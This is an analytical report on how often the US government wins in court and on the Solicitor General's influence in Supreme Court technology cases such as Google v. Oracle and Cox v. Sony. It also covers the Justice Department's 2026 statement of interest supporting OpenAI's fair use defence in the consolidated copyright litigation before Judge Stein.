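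Some of the government's losses may also be due to the departure of experienced lawyers. Democracy Docket mentions that many officials have left the Justice Department or been forced out. Studies of the Supreme Court and of public defenders suggest that experienced lawyers get better results, so losing them should hurt the government before judges of either party.

### Pressure on judges

In 2025 Trump and some members of Congress called for the impeachment of judges who had ruled against him. The government still lost about 75% of district judges' rulings that year, which suggests that the calls did not frighten district judges in general. Individual judges may still have been affected, and the figure doesn't show how judges would have ruled without the threats.

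The Supreme Court puts a more ordinary kind of pressure on lower courts. Bloomberg Law's *Emergency Docket Tops Year's Highlights at Supreme Court* (2025) describes a rare rebuke from Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote that lower courts were ignoring the Court's precedents. Lower courts have a duty to follow those precedents, so doing so does not make them less independent. But the Court issues many emergency orders without explaining them, which makes it hard for judges to know how to apply them to a different policy.

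### Starting rates for forecasting a case

Someone forecasting an AI case in which the government is a party could start from these rates and then adjust for the facts:

| Type of proceeding | Government's chance of winning | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| District court ruling on a challenge to federal policy | 25% | New York Times tally for 2025 |
| Appeals court ruling on such a challenge | 50% | The same tally |
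| Emergency application by the government to the Supreme Court | 70% | Second-term counts of 78% to 83%, lowered for the weaker recent results |
| Argued Supreme Court case | 50% | Feldman's votes and Brown and Epstein's recent win rates |

When an AI developer sues the government, as Anthropic did in 2026, a forecast should start from the 25% rate. Once an appeals court names its panel, the forecast should move far from 50%, up for Trump appointees and down for Democratic ones. The 70% rate applies only after the SG has filed an application. Most cases will never reach that stage, since the SG had filed 41 applications by late September 2026, compared with 1,000 lawsuits by mid-November.

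These rates come mostly from disputes over immigration, spending and federal jobs, and from one administration. They also don't cover private lawsuits in which the government only files a brief. For those, the best figure is still the Solicitor General's success rate as an amicus in argued Supreme Court cases, about 75%. No comparable count exists for statements of interest in trial courts.

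## Does the advantage hold in Supreme Court technology cases?

In technology cases, the side that the Solicitor General (SG) backs still wins about 70% of the time in the Supreme Court. The justices often adopt the SG's reasoning as well in patent cases, but they seldom do in disputes over what copyright covers, even when both kinds of case concern software.

### Thirty-one copyright cases

Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, was the first to study the SG's record in copyright. She examined the 31 copyright cases that the Court has agreed to hear since 1984. Only some concerned new technology, while others were about shampoo labels, cheerleading uniforms and a sculpture.

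The Solicitor General took part in 20 of the 31 cases, 17 as an amicus and three as a party. Before 2000, the office filed as an amicus in two of eleven private copyright disputes; since then, it has done so in 15 of 17. One of the 20 cases ended in a 4–4 tie, which leaves the lower court's ruling in place without setting a precedent. The Solicitor General's side won 13 of the other 19, or 68%.

| Main question | Cases decided with the SG taking part | Won by the SG's side |
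|---|---|---|
| Procedure, such as registering a copyright | 4 | 4 |
| Whether a copyright statute is constitutional | 2 | 2 |
| Remedies, such as damages and legal fees | 4 | 2 |
| Substance: what copyright covers, who owns it and who infringes it | 9 | 5 |

By Samuelson's reading, the Court accepted the SG's reasoning in seven of the 17 amicus cases (41%), but in only one of the ten cases about substance, which include the tie.

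She compares the 41% with the SG's usual success rate of about 75% as an amicus, but the 41% is a rate of agreement with the SG's argument, while the 75% is a win rate. The SG's side won 11 of the 16 amicus cases that the Court decided, or 69%. An SG whose true success rate was 75% would do that badly or worse by chance about 37% of the time, so the win rate is little evidence that copyright is different.

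The difference between the Court's reasoning and the SG's is better evidence. Samuelson's view of how far the Court departed from the SG is partly a judgement, and she had publicly supported Google in one of the cases. But some of the departures are clear. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film studios and record companies sued the maker of file-sharing software. The SG backed them and proposed a new test, based on how much of the software's use was infringing and whether the business depended on infringement. All nine justices ruled for the studios, but they did so because the company had encouraged its users to infringe, a theory the SG had covered only in a short passage at the end of the brief.

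Much the same happened in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), a case about a company that streamed broadcast television to subscribers over the internet. The SG argued that Aereo itself "performed" the programmes because it owned and controlled the whole system. The Court ruled against Aereo on the narrower ground that its service closely resembled cable television, which Congress had chosen to bring under the Copyright Act. But it followed the SG's suggestion to leave questions about cloud computing for later cases.

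The exception is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). The photographer Lynn Goldsmith and the foundation had argued over whether Warhol's 1984 portraits of the musician Prince, based on her photograph, were fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. The Solicitor General argued that the Court needed to consider only the foundation's 2016 licence of one portrait to a magazine, and seven justices decided the case on that basis.

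Samuelson's *Did the Solicitor General Hijack Warhol v. Goldsmith?* (2024) describes how much the Solicitor General's brief changed the case. No other brief had made the argument the justices adopted, so they probably took it from the Solicitor General. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a win on a point the supported party had also argued.

### Why copyright advice persuades less

Samuelson's main explanation is that the SG's advice has been predictable. In 18 of the 20 cases, the SG favoured the broader reading of copyright protection, usually alongside the film, music and publishing industries. Copyright Office lawyers signed ten of the SG's fifteen amicus briefs in copyright cases after 2005. Their expertise in registering copyrights may explain why the SG did so well in the procedure cases. Questions such as how far fair use extends have mostly been left to judges.

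The justices may also feel less need for the SG's help in copyright cases. Several former lawyers from the SG's office told Samuelson that the justices find copyright easier to grasp than patents. When the justices wanted to know about practical consequences, they often relied on other amici. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), about a student who resold cheap foreign textbooks, they cited a library association's warning about 200 million foreign books in American libraries.

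*Kirtsaeng* was the third case in which the SG had argued that copyright owners could block imports of lawfully made goods. All nine justices had rejected the argument in 1998, and the second case was the tie. An SG who chose sides only by their chances of winning would have dropped the argument sooner. The government had a reason to persist because it had told other countries in trade negotiations that copyright owners could control imports. If the SG's success elsewhere comes partly from choosing likely winners, we would expect a weaker record in a field where policy decides the government's side in advance.

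### Patents and the Federal Circuit

The SG's record in patent cases is far better. Samuelson cites a 92% success rate for the SG as amicus, a figure from *Stepping Out of the Solicitor General's Shadow* (Gugliuzza and Koivula 2023). She adds that the SG has recently been somewhat less successful, especially as a party.

Duffy (2010), in *The Federal Circuit in the Shadow of the Solicitor General*, traces the SG's influence to 1982, when Congress created a single appeals court, the Federal Circuit, to hear patent appeals from the whole country. The Supreme Court usually finds cases worth hearing by looking for disagreements between appeals courts, and now there were almost none in patent law. The justices needed another way to tell when the Federal Circuit might be wrong, so they turned to the SG, who can draw on the expertise of the Patent and Trademark Office.

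The Court had never asked for the SG's views on a patent petition before its 1994 Term. In the 2000 to 2008 Terms it did so 19 times in cases about patents or their overlap with antitrust law. These made up more than 10% of all its requests for the SG's views, although patent cases had not exceeded 2.25% of its decisions for half a century. The Court followed 17 of the 19 recommendations that Duffy lists from the 1994 Term onwards, including all four to hear a case.

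The SG's advice shaped both the Supreme Court's decision to hear *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007) and its ruling. Patent law forbids supplying the components of a patented invention from the United States for assembly abroad. Microsoft had sent master copies of Windows to foreign manufacturers, who copied them and installed the copies on computers. The Federal Circuit held Microsoft liable for those copies. The SG advised the justices to take the case, then argued that only a physical copy of software can be a component and that Microsoft had not supplied the installed copies from the United States.

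The Court reversed. It referred to the SG's arguments four times, agreeing each time, and near the end of its opinion it closely followed a paragraph of the SG's brief. Like the SG, the Court noted that Congress knows how easily people can copy software, cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as an example of a law on the subject, and left any change to Congress.

A year later, in *Quanta v. LG Electronics*, the Court considered when selling a licensed computer component uses up the patent owner's rights. The SG proposed that it should if the component is a material part of the invention and has no substantial use that avoids infringement. The Court's test was very similar, requiring the component to include all the inventive aspects of the patent and have no reasonable non-infringing use.

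Duffy counted 13 patent cases that the Supreme Court had decided since 1996 in which the Solicitor General (SG) took part. In nine of them, the SG wanted a different result from the Federal Circuit's and won every time. Duffy calculated that an SG with the usual 72% success rate would have only a 5% chance of winning all nine.

The SG's side won 11 of the 13 cases, but that record looks less remarkable because a lawyer who always backed the petitioner would also have won 11. The Court set aside the Federal Circuit's judgment in that many cases. The SG's two losses were a case about states' immunity from patent suits and *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), about when courts should order an infringer to stop. Even in *eBay*, the Court used the legal test that the SG had endorsed and disagreed only about whether the Federal Circuit had applied it.

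The similar wording is harder to explain by the base rate. The similarity suggests that the SG influenced the content of the law, whether or not the SG changed who won. Duffy thinks this influence is acceptable in moderation, since the SG's office has more patent experience than most appeals judges had before 1982. He warns the justices to check whether a position has lasted through several administrations, because investors need patent rights to be stable.

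### Google v. Oracle

*Google v. Oracle* is the clearest case of the Court rejecting the SG's advice on technology. It reached the justices twice:

1. Google copied about 11,500 lines of Java, a programming language that Oracle had acquired, into its Android phone software. The lines, called declarations, let programmers call up ready-made functions with commands they already know. Google wrote its own code to carry out the functions. Oracle sued.
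2. In 2014 the Federal Circuit ruled that copyright protects the declarations. It heard the appeal because the suit had also included patent claims.
3. Google asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, and the justices invited the SG's views. The SG advised against review, partly because nobody had yet settled whether Google's copying was fair use. The Court refused the case in 2015.
4. A jury then found fair use, but in 2018 the Federal Circuit overturned its verdict.
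5. Google petitioned again, and the Court again asked the SG, who again advised against review. This time the justices took the case.
6. The SG filed another brief, supporting Oracle on both copyright protection and fair use.
7. In April 2021 the Court ruled 6–2 for Google. It assumed, without deciding, that copyright covers the declarations, and held that Google's use was fair.

Courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair. The SG and the Court disagreed on all of them:

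| Factor | The SG's view | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Commercial, and the same purpose as the original | Transformative, because it helped programmers create new products |
| Nature of the copied work | Gave this factor no weight | Favoured Google, because declarations are further from the core of copyright than most code |
| Amount copied | 11,500 lines is substantial | Only 0.4% of the Java material at issue, and Google needed it so that programmers could use their skills |
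| Effect on the market | "Overwhelming evidence" of harm to Oracle | The jury heard conflicting evidence, and Android served a different market |

Almost none of the Solicitor General's reasoning appears in the Court's opinion in *Google v. Oracle*. The Court did not mention the Solicitor General's brief but quoted five briefs from Google's supporters, including one from Microsoft and one from 83 computer scientists. More amici backed Oracle than Google, but Google had much broader support within the software industry.

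In the first brief, written under President Obama, the SG called Google's worries about compatibility "substantial and important" and suggested that fair use could address them. The Court eventually decided the case on fair use, but by then the SG, under President Trump, was arguing that no reasonable jury could have found Google's use fair. Justices who simply trusted the office could have found some support for either side in its briefs.

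The SG also started from a weak position, because Oracle was the respondent and the Court had taken the case against the SG's advice.

### Cox v. Sony

Five years later the government won with the opposite approach. Cox Communications, an internet provider, had received hundreds of thousands of notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally, but it rarely cut anyone off. Sony Music and other record companies sued, and in 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion. According to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), the Fourth Circuit threw out the award but upheld the finding that Cox was contributorily liable, meaning responsible for its part in the subscribers' infringement.

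Both sides in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* asked the Supreme Court for review. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court asked for the Solicitor General's views on 25 November 2024, shortly after Trump's re-election, and his new administration answered on 27 May 2025. The Solicitor General recommended hearing Cox's petition and refusing the record companies', which concerned a different theory of liability. The Court did both on 30 June.

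The SG then filed a second brief, on the merits, and the justices granted its request for time at oral argument. On 1 December 2025 a deputy SG argued alongside Cox's lawyer, Joshua Rosenkranz, who had won *Kirtsaeng* against the SG. Paul Clement, a former SG, argued for the record companies.

The government mainly argued that a company is not liable just because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing, and that it must intend to promote the infringement. On 25 March 2026 the Court ruled for Cox without dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. Mayer Brown, a law firm that filed a brief on Cox's side, explains in *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) that a plaintiff can show this intent only by proving that the provider encouraged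 infringement or offered a service tailored to it, with no substantial lawful use.

The government's central argument therefore appears in the opinion, unlike in *Google v. Oracle*. But that does not show that the justices took it from the government, because Cox made the same argument, and companies including Google, Amazon and Microsoft also supported Cox. The Court based its rule on its own decisions in *Grokster* and in *Sony v. Universal*, the 1984 case that let Sony keep selling video recorders.

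The vote also makes it unlikely that the SG decided the outcome. All nine justices sided with Cox, so the SG would have had to win over at least five of them to change the result. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority's rule was too narrow and would have let copyright owners use other theories of liability, but she still concluded that the evidence against Cox was too weak.

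The SG's advice probably mattered more in choosing the case. The Court invited a brief on the two petitions and followed its recommendations, which limited the case to the issue on which the government thought the Fourth Circuit was wrong. The government had also changed sides since *Grokster*, where it wanted broader liability for a technology company than the justices accepted. In *Cox* it took a position closer to what the Court had already decided, as a good predictor of the Court's votes would have done.

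### Online platforms

Four cases about online platforms show how varied the results can be, and how hard they sometimes are to count.

In *Apple v. Pepper* (2019), iPhone owners accused Apple of using its control of the App Store to raise prices. The government supported Apple, arguing that the owners could not sue under antitrust law because app developers set the prices. Apple lost 5–4.

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued Google over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. A law called Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post. The government argued that the law does not protect YouTube's own recommendations, and asked the justices to set aside the ruling for Google and send the case back. The justices did so without deciding what Section 230 means. The family's claims seemed likely to fail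 anyway because of *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Court decided the same day. In that case the government backed Twitter against a similar claim, and Twitter won unanimously.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies remove or rank posts. The Court asked for the Solicitor General's views and agreed to hear the two questions she recommended. The government then supported NetChoice, the companies' trade group, on First Amendment grounds. One appeals court had ruled for NetChoice and another against it, and the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because neither court had properly considered everything the laws covered.

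If we count judgments, the government's side won one *Moody* case and lost the other. But a majority of the justices agreed with the government that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, and that guidance helped the companies more than the mixed result suggests.

### Different, or just a small sample?

The table brings together the technology cases above in which the government was an amicus:

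| Case | Side the government backed | Did that side win? | Did the Court adopt the government's main reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) | Petitioner | Yes | No |
| *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) | Respondent | No | Yes, on the legal test |
| *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007) | Petitioner | Yes | Yes |
| *Quanta v. LG Electronics* (2008) | Petitioner | Yes | Yes |
| *ABC v. Aereo* (2014) | Petitioner | Yes | Only in part |
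| *Apple v. Pepper* (2019) | Petitioner | No | No |
| *Google v. Oracle* (2021) | Respondent | No | No |
| *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) | Petitioner, in asking for a fresh ruling | Yes | Court did not decide |
| *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) | Petitioner | Yes | Only in part |
| *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) | Petitioner in one case, respondent in the other | Mixed | Yes, on the First Amendment |
| *Cox v. Sony* (2026) | Petitioner | Yes | Yes |

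Leaving out *Moody*, the government's side won seven of ten cases, or 70%. This is close to the SG's usual 75% as an amicus, but with only ten cases, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The list also doesn't include all of the Court's technology cases.

The base rate explains most of the seven wins. The government backed the petitioner in eight of the ten cases, so an SG with no influence would be expected to win about six:

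8 × 70% + 2 × 30% = 6.2

If the SG had the advantage of about 20 percentage points that Kearney and Merrill found across all subjects, the expected number of wins would be 8.2. The actual number, seven, is almost midway between 8.2 and the number expected without that advantage, so we cannot tell from these cases whether the SG's usual advantage extends to technology. Roughly 40 similar cases would be needed to tell the two possibilities apart reliably.

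Win counts alone also leave it uncertain whether the SG does better in patent cases than in copyright cases. The SG's side won 11 of 13 patent cases in Duffy's count and 13 of 19 copyright cases in Samuelson's. If the SG's true success rate were the same in both fields, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of patents about 27% of the time.

The evidence that the SG's reasoning carries less weight in copyright is stronger, though Samuelson and Duffy did not measure it by a common standard. In patent cases the Court has repeatedly adopted tests close to the SG's, sometimes explicitly crediting the SG. In copyright cases it has criticised the SG's arguments more often than it has praised them. Technology itself does not seem to be the cause, because *Microsoft v. AT&T*, a patent case, and *Google v. Oracle*, a copyright case, were both about copying software. The difference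 is that the justices think they need the government's help more with patent law than with copyright law.

Whether the advantage holds matters for the AI copyright cases, in which the government has already argued that training is fair use. The Solicitor General has taken part in only two of the Court's fair use cases. The justices followed the Solicitor General's reasoning closely in *Warhol* and rejected it on every factor in *Google v. Oracle*.

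## What happens when the government backs a technology company in a lower court?

The Solicitor General's record in the Supreme Court is a poor guide to how lower courts will rule. Other officials usually sign the government's filings in lower courts, and trial judges have to settle facts as well as law. The government's most important filing in an AI case so far is its statement of interest supporting OpenAI, dated 1 September 2026. The trial judge has not yet ruled, so the statement's likely effect has to be estimated from how judges have treated similar filings and an older case in which the government backed the chipmaker Qualcomm and Qualcomm won.

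### How often the government files

The Justice Department's list of antitrust statements allows a count by administration:

| Administration | Filings on the list | Filings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | 2 | 0.25 |
| Trump, first term | 31 | 8 |
| Biden | 28 | 7 |
| Trump, second term, to 6 July 2026 | 21 | 14 |

A few entries are replies or supplements to earlier filings, so there are slightly fewer lawsuits than entries. Many concern estate agents' commissions, hospitals, food prices or college sports. Five of the 21 from the second Trump term involve Apple, Samsung or the patent-licensing company InterDigital.

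The increase is steeper in intellectual property. According to the legal news service MLex's *Trump DOJ sets unmatched pace for statements of interest in IP cases*, the department has filed these statements in private suits at nearly three times the rate of Trump's first term, and more often than under any recent predecessor. MLex found that the filings emphasize American technological competitiveness more consistently than stronger IP protection, which would explain why the department might want strong patents in one case and weak copyright claims in another.

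### How judges have responded

The antitrust list gives titles and dates but not results, which would be hard to score because the department often argues one point of law without saying who should win. Many cases also settle, and a judge can accept the department's point and still rule against the side it helps.

Between November 2023 and March 2025, the Justice Department told four courts that competitors can fix prices illegally by relying on the same pricing software. In the two cases about rents, it also urged the judges to treat this as illegal in itself, so that tenants would not have to prove it harmed competition.

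| Case | What the software priced | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| *In re RealPage* | Rents | Let the main claims continue, but refused to treat the conduct as illegal in itself |
| *Duffy v. Yardi* | Rents | Let the case continue and treated the conduct as illegal in itself |
| *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* | Casino hotel rooms | Dismissed the case |
| *In re MultiPlan* | Insurers' payments to doctors and hospitals | Let most of the claims continue |

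The plaintiffs, whose theory the department supported, got past this first stage in three of the four cases. But the two judges in the rent cases received nearly the same advice from the department and ruled in opposite ways. District judges evidently do not treat the department's reading of a statute as decisive, even when the department has long experience enforcing it.

The Justice Department had more success in the Google Books case. In 2009 it objected to a settlement between Google and the Authors Guild, and the parties renegotiated. It objected again in 2010, and in 2011 Judge Denny Chin rejected the revised version, partly for reasons the department had given. Both sides in a settlement want the judge to approve it, so an outside critic adds more than in a contested case like OpenAI's, where skilled lawyers already argue both positions.

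### *FTC v. Qualcomm*

Qualcomm makes modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns patents that phone makers cannot avoid using. In January 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency that shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, sued the company in California. The FTC objected that Qualcomm sold chips only to phone makers that also paid for a patent licence, and that it refused to license its patents to rival chipmakers. One of the FTC's three commissioners at the time voted against suing.

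The Justice Department entered the case on Qualcomm's side, against its fellow agency:

1. On 2 May 2019, after the trial but before the ruling, it asked Judge Lucy Koh to hold a separate hearing on remedies if she found that Qualcomm had broken the law.
2. On 21 May Koh ruled for the FTC without holding that hearing. She ordered Qualcomm to license its rivals, to stop making chip sales conditional on a patent licence, and to renegotiate existing licences.
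3. On 16 July the department supported Qualcomm's request that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspend parts of the order during the appeal. Officials of the defence and energy departments supplied declarations that the order could weaken a company on which the United States relied for 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks.
4. On 23 August three appeals judges suspended those parts of the order.
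5. On 11 August 2020 the Ninth Circuit unanimously reversed Koh's ruling. It later refused to rehear the case, and the FTC did not go to the Supreme Court.

The first filing had no effect because Koh did not hold the hearing. The July filing probably mattered more. Judges deciding whether to suspend an order have to consider the public interest, and the government had an authority on national security that Qualcomm lacked. The appeals judges mentioned the defence and energy departments' concerns and noted that the government was divided over the ruling. They also found that Qualcomm had raised serious questions about the law, and that might have been enough to suspend the order without the declarations.

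The 2020 reversal is weaker evidence of influence. The judges held that antitrust law did not require Qualcomm to license its competitors, and that the FTC had mostly shown harm to Qualcomm's customers, the phone makers, when it needed to show harm to competition among chipmakers. Neither point depends on national security. The Justice Department supported Qualcomm again at this stage, but Qualcomm's own lawyers had made the same arguments.

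Appeals courts overturn only a small minority of civil judgments, so the reversal was unusual. But Koh's ruling was more vulnerable than most because it rested on a theory that had divided the FTC from the start. The government probably contributed most clearly to the suspension, which spared Qualcomm from rewriting its licences in the year before it won.

A simple success rate cannot even classify this case. The FTC is part of the federal government, so the government both won and lost.

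### The department's case for OpenAI

The OpenAI litigation combines about a dozen suits by newspapers, magazines and authors, which a judicial panel sent to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in 2025. The central question is whether it was fair use for OpenAI and Microsoft to train their models on copyrighted articles and books. In its 20-page *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the US Department of Justice asked Stein to rule that it was.

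#### The national interest

To explain the government's interest in a private copyright dispute, the department cited executive orders that make American dominance in AI national policy. It also warned that legal obstacles to training AI models would help foreign adversaries that do not face them, and said the models help officials analyse intelligence.

It also argued that requiring developers to buy licences would limit competition, because only the largest technology companies could afford them and most of the money would go to "legacy media outlets" with big archives. Without that cost, it said, small publishers could use AI to compete with the New York Times.

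The department offered less evidence for these claims than it had in *Qualcomm*, where officials described in declarations what the court's order would do to a particular supplier. This time, it relied on executive orders and a 2022 article by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, for its national security claims. The filing also takes no position on whether licensing would be feasible. Fischer and Flynn report that Vivek Shah, who heads Ziff Davis, one of the publishers suing OpenAI, calls the government's reasoning muddled for this reason.

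The strength of the competition argument depends on whether developers can license the text they need. Some can license part of it. The marketing news site PPC Land notes that the Times has sued three AI companies while licensing its work to a fourth. The copyright scholar Sag argues in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that such deals cover a tiny fraction of the text leading models need, and that licensing cannot work for billions of separate rights.

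#### Training and outputs

The department's legal argument depends on dividing the making of a chatbot into three stages:

| Stage | What the developer or model does | The department's position |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The developer collects and stores the works | None |
| Training | The developer copies the works to feed them through the model, which learns statistical patterns from them | Fair use |
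| Output | The model answers users | Depends on the answer. One that reconstructs an article may infringe, but one that only competes with it does no harm that copyright recognises |

The first of the four fair use factors is whether the new use has a different purpose from the original. The department calls training "extraordinarily transformative" because the Times writes articles to inform readers, while OpenAI copies them to build a tool that can edit, translate and answer questions. On the third factor, the amount copied, the department concedes that training involves copying whole works but argues that the public never sees those copies.

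The Justice Department cites two Supreme Court cases in which the Solicitor General had taken part. It cites *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, where the justices followed the Solicitor General's advice, for the rule that a court must examine each use separately. It also relies heavily on *Google v. Oracle*, where they rejected the Solicitor General's advice on every fair use factor, for the principle that copying can be fair if it lets people create new things.

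The department also relies on the Second Circuit's 2015 decision that Google could scan millions of books for its search engine. That ruling binds Stein, since his court is in the Second Circuit. As the department says, the appeals court considered Google's search tool, its short excerpts and its copies for libraries separately. But it found all three fair, so it did not have to decide what happens when the copying looks fair but the product built from it does not.

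#### Market dilution

The fourth factor is the effect of the use on the market for the original. Under the market dilution theory, a court can count the harm from large numbers of AI-written works that compete with human ones, even if none of them copies a sentence.

The publishers calculate that a million articles of 500 words each would cost about $6,800 to generate at OpenAI's published prices, or less than a cent per article. If such articles took a tenth of a newspaper's readers without repeating its wording, a judge who accepts market dilution would count the lost readers against OpenAI. On the department's view, none of that loss would count, because copyright protects an author's expression and doesn't give anyone a right to be free of competition.

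The department gave the example of the novelist Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argued that if general competition counted, Didion would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published.

That is a good objection to dilution as a general rule, but the comparison with a single writer leaves out the scale that worries publishers. One novelist who learns from Hemingway cannot produce a million stories for $6,800. The department replies that Congress should change the principles if a new technology calls for different ones.

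The department also treats outputs inconsistently. It tells Stein that harm from future outputs is irrelevant to whether training is fair. But when it lists the benefits of training, it counts journalists who edit with AI, people who write songs and film scripts with it, and officials who use it to analyse facts. All of those benefits come from outputs. A judge could count both the benefits and the harms of outputs, or neither, but counting only the benefits favours OpenAI.

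### The Copyright Office's different view

The Copyright Office, the part of the Library of Congress that registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, had reached a different conclusion in May 2025. According to the law firm Mintz's *US Copyright Office Releases Third Report on AI Copyrightability* (2025), the office avoided a general rule and said that whether AI training is fair use depends heavily on context. But it suggested that commercial training may fall outside fair use and endorsed a version of market dilution.

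President Trump fired the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, within days of the report's release. She sued to keep her post, and the case continues. The department called the report's reasoning "threadbare" in a footnote and said the report deserved no deference under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

After *Loper Bright*, Stein need not defer to the department's reading of the Copyright Act any more than to Perlmutter's. He may still give an official's view the respect that its reasoning and the official's experience deserve. The Copyright Office has the stronger claim to experience, because its lawyers have signed most of the Solicitor General's recent copyright briefs and none signed this one.

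### Fair use rulings without the government

In 2025, before the government had taken a side, three federal trial judges decided whether AI developers had made fair use of training material:

| Case | Was the training fair use? | The judge's view of competition |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* | No | Ross had used a legal publisher's material to build a rival research tool |
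| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Yes | Rejected market dilution, comparing training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Yes, on the evidence in that case | Accepted market dilution in principle, but the authors had hardly argued it |

The developer therefore won on training in two of the three cases. *Ross* is the least similar to OpenAI's case, because the tool in that case was a search engine for lawyers that did not write its own text. The Third Circuit was still considering the case in September 2026, according to Sag.

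*Bartz* and *Kadrey* concerned models like ChatGPT and came from the same California court, days apart. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup called the training "spectacularly" transformative, and the Justice Department quoted him with approval. But he refused to excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but warned that developers will generally need to pay for the books they train on.

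The department called Chhabria's treatment of the fourth factor "deeply flawed". It noted that his remarks on dilution were not necessary to his decision and that the parties had not briefed the issue. Both points are fair, so Stein is free to ignore the theory. But the authors lost *Kadrey* because they had not developed the dilution argument, and the publishers in New York have now argued it at length.

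The Times also argues that these cases are a poor guide to its own, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*. The California authors did not show that AI outputs competed with their books, and rulings from that court do not bind a judge in New York. Sag notes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's ruling would be the first in the Second Circuit on training language models, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

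### How people received the filing

Supporters mostly agreed with the filing's legal argument. Sag broadly agrees with it and thinks it continues a line of cases on search engines and plagiarism detectors, in which courts allowed copying that did not pass the author's expression on to the public. He called the filing a huge victory for OpenAI but added that the judge is free to ignore it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients that the government had turned a policy debate into a position in litigation. On 30 October, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive filings, ending with the government's (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

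Critics objected to both the argument and the way the department reached it. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026), a report for the book trade, called the intervention "highly unusual". On 28 September the Times and four other news plaintiffs filed a 21-page response. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), they told Stein that the department had ignored both the evidence in the case and the Copyright Office, and asked him to give the department's view "little weight".

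The complaint about process rests largely on Fischer and Flynn's finding that the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. They add that no career antitrust lawyer signed it, though such lawyers sign many statements of interest. Their absence matters because about a page of the filing concerns competition among AI developers and publishers.

In November, seven House Democrats prepared a letter asking Attorney General Todd Blanche for every draft and the names of any outside companies that had supplied legal analysis or other material. Fischer, who obtained a copy, reports that they also asked why the department had intervened, since the administration had earlier supported leaving the question to the courts.

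The department can answer that last question fairly easily. The administration's March 2026 policy framework already contained the view that training does not violate copyright law, and the judge can still reject the brief. The questions about outside influence are harder to dismiss, but nobody has published evidence that a company shaped the filing. No Republicans signed the letter. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027 and will then be able to demand documents.

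Stein probably learns little from the government's support for OpenAI. An administration committed to American dominance in AI would be expected to back AI training whether the legal case was strong or weak, and under the signalling theory of Bailey and his colleagues, predictable advice carries little information. The filing does depart from the Solicitor General's record of favouring broader copyright in 18 of 20 Supreme Court cases, which could make it more informative, but the officials who wrote it had no such habit and did not consult the Solicitor General's office.

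### The motions before Judge Stein

On 4 September OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs all moved for summary judgment, which means asking the judge to decide issues without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. PPC Land's account of the motions shows how much of the dispute the department's argument would leave open:

| Question | Main evidence | If Stein adopts the department's view |
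|---|---|---|
| Does ChatGPT reproduce articles? | OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim passages in 20 million conversations. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and drew out parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works at issue | Still open, as a separate question |
| Did OpenAI obtain the articles lawfully? | The publishers say that OpenAI used an archive of 1.8 million Times articles licensed only for non-commercial language research and teaching | Still open |
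| Does AI take the publishers' readers? | The publishers point to cheap AI-written news sites. OpenAI's economist found that people who took up ChatGPT visited the publishers' sites as much as before | Mostly irrelevant to training |

So even if the court fully accepted the department's argument, the case would not end. In *Bartz*, for example, Anthropic won on training but still paid $1.5 billion over how it had acquired the books.

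The publishers also make a claim about "grounding", in which a chatbot fetches web pages and uses them to answer a question. The department did not discuss this claim. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told Stein that the training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers probably is not.

The government's view is now one of many. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, found that most of the 52 briefs filed by the time of writing supported the publishers. Some briefs are hard to classify. OpenAI quoted Sag's brief as one of 20 supporting it, but Hendrix lists it as supporting neither party.

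Stein had not ruled on fair use by late November. He also had not mentioned the government's statement in any order reported by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows the case closely. The blog's author is Edward Lee, a law professor, and the department cited his article against market dilution.

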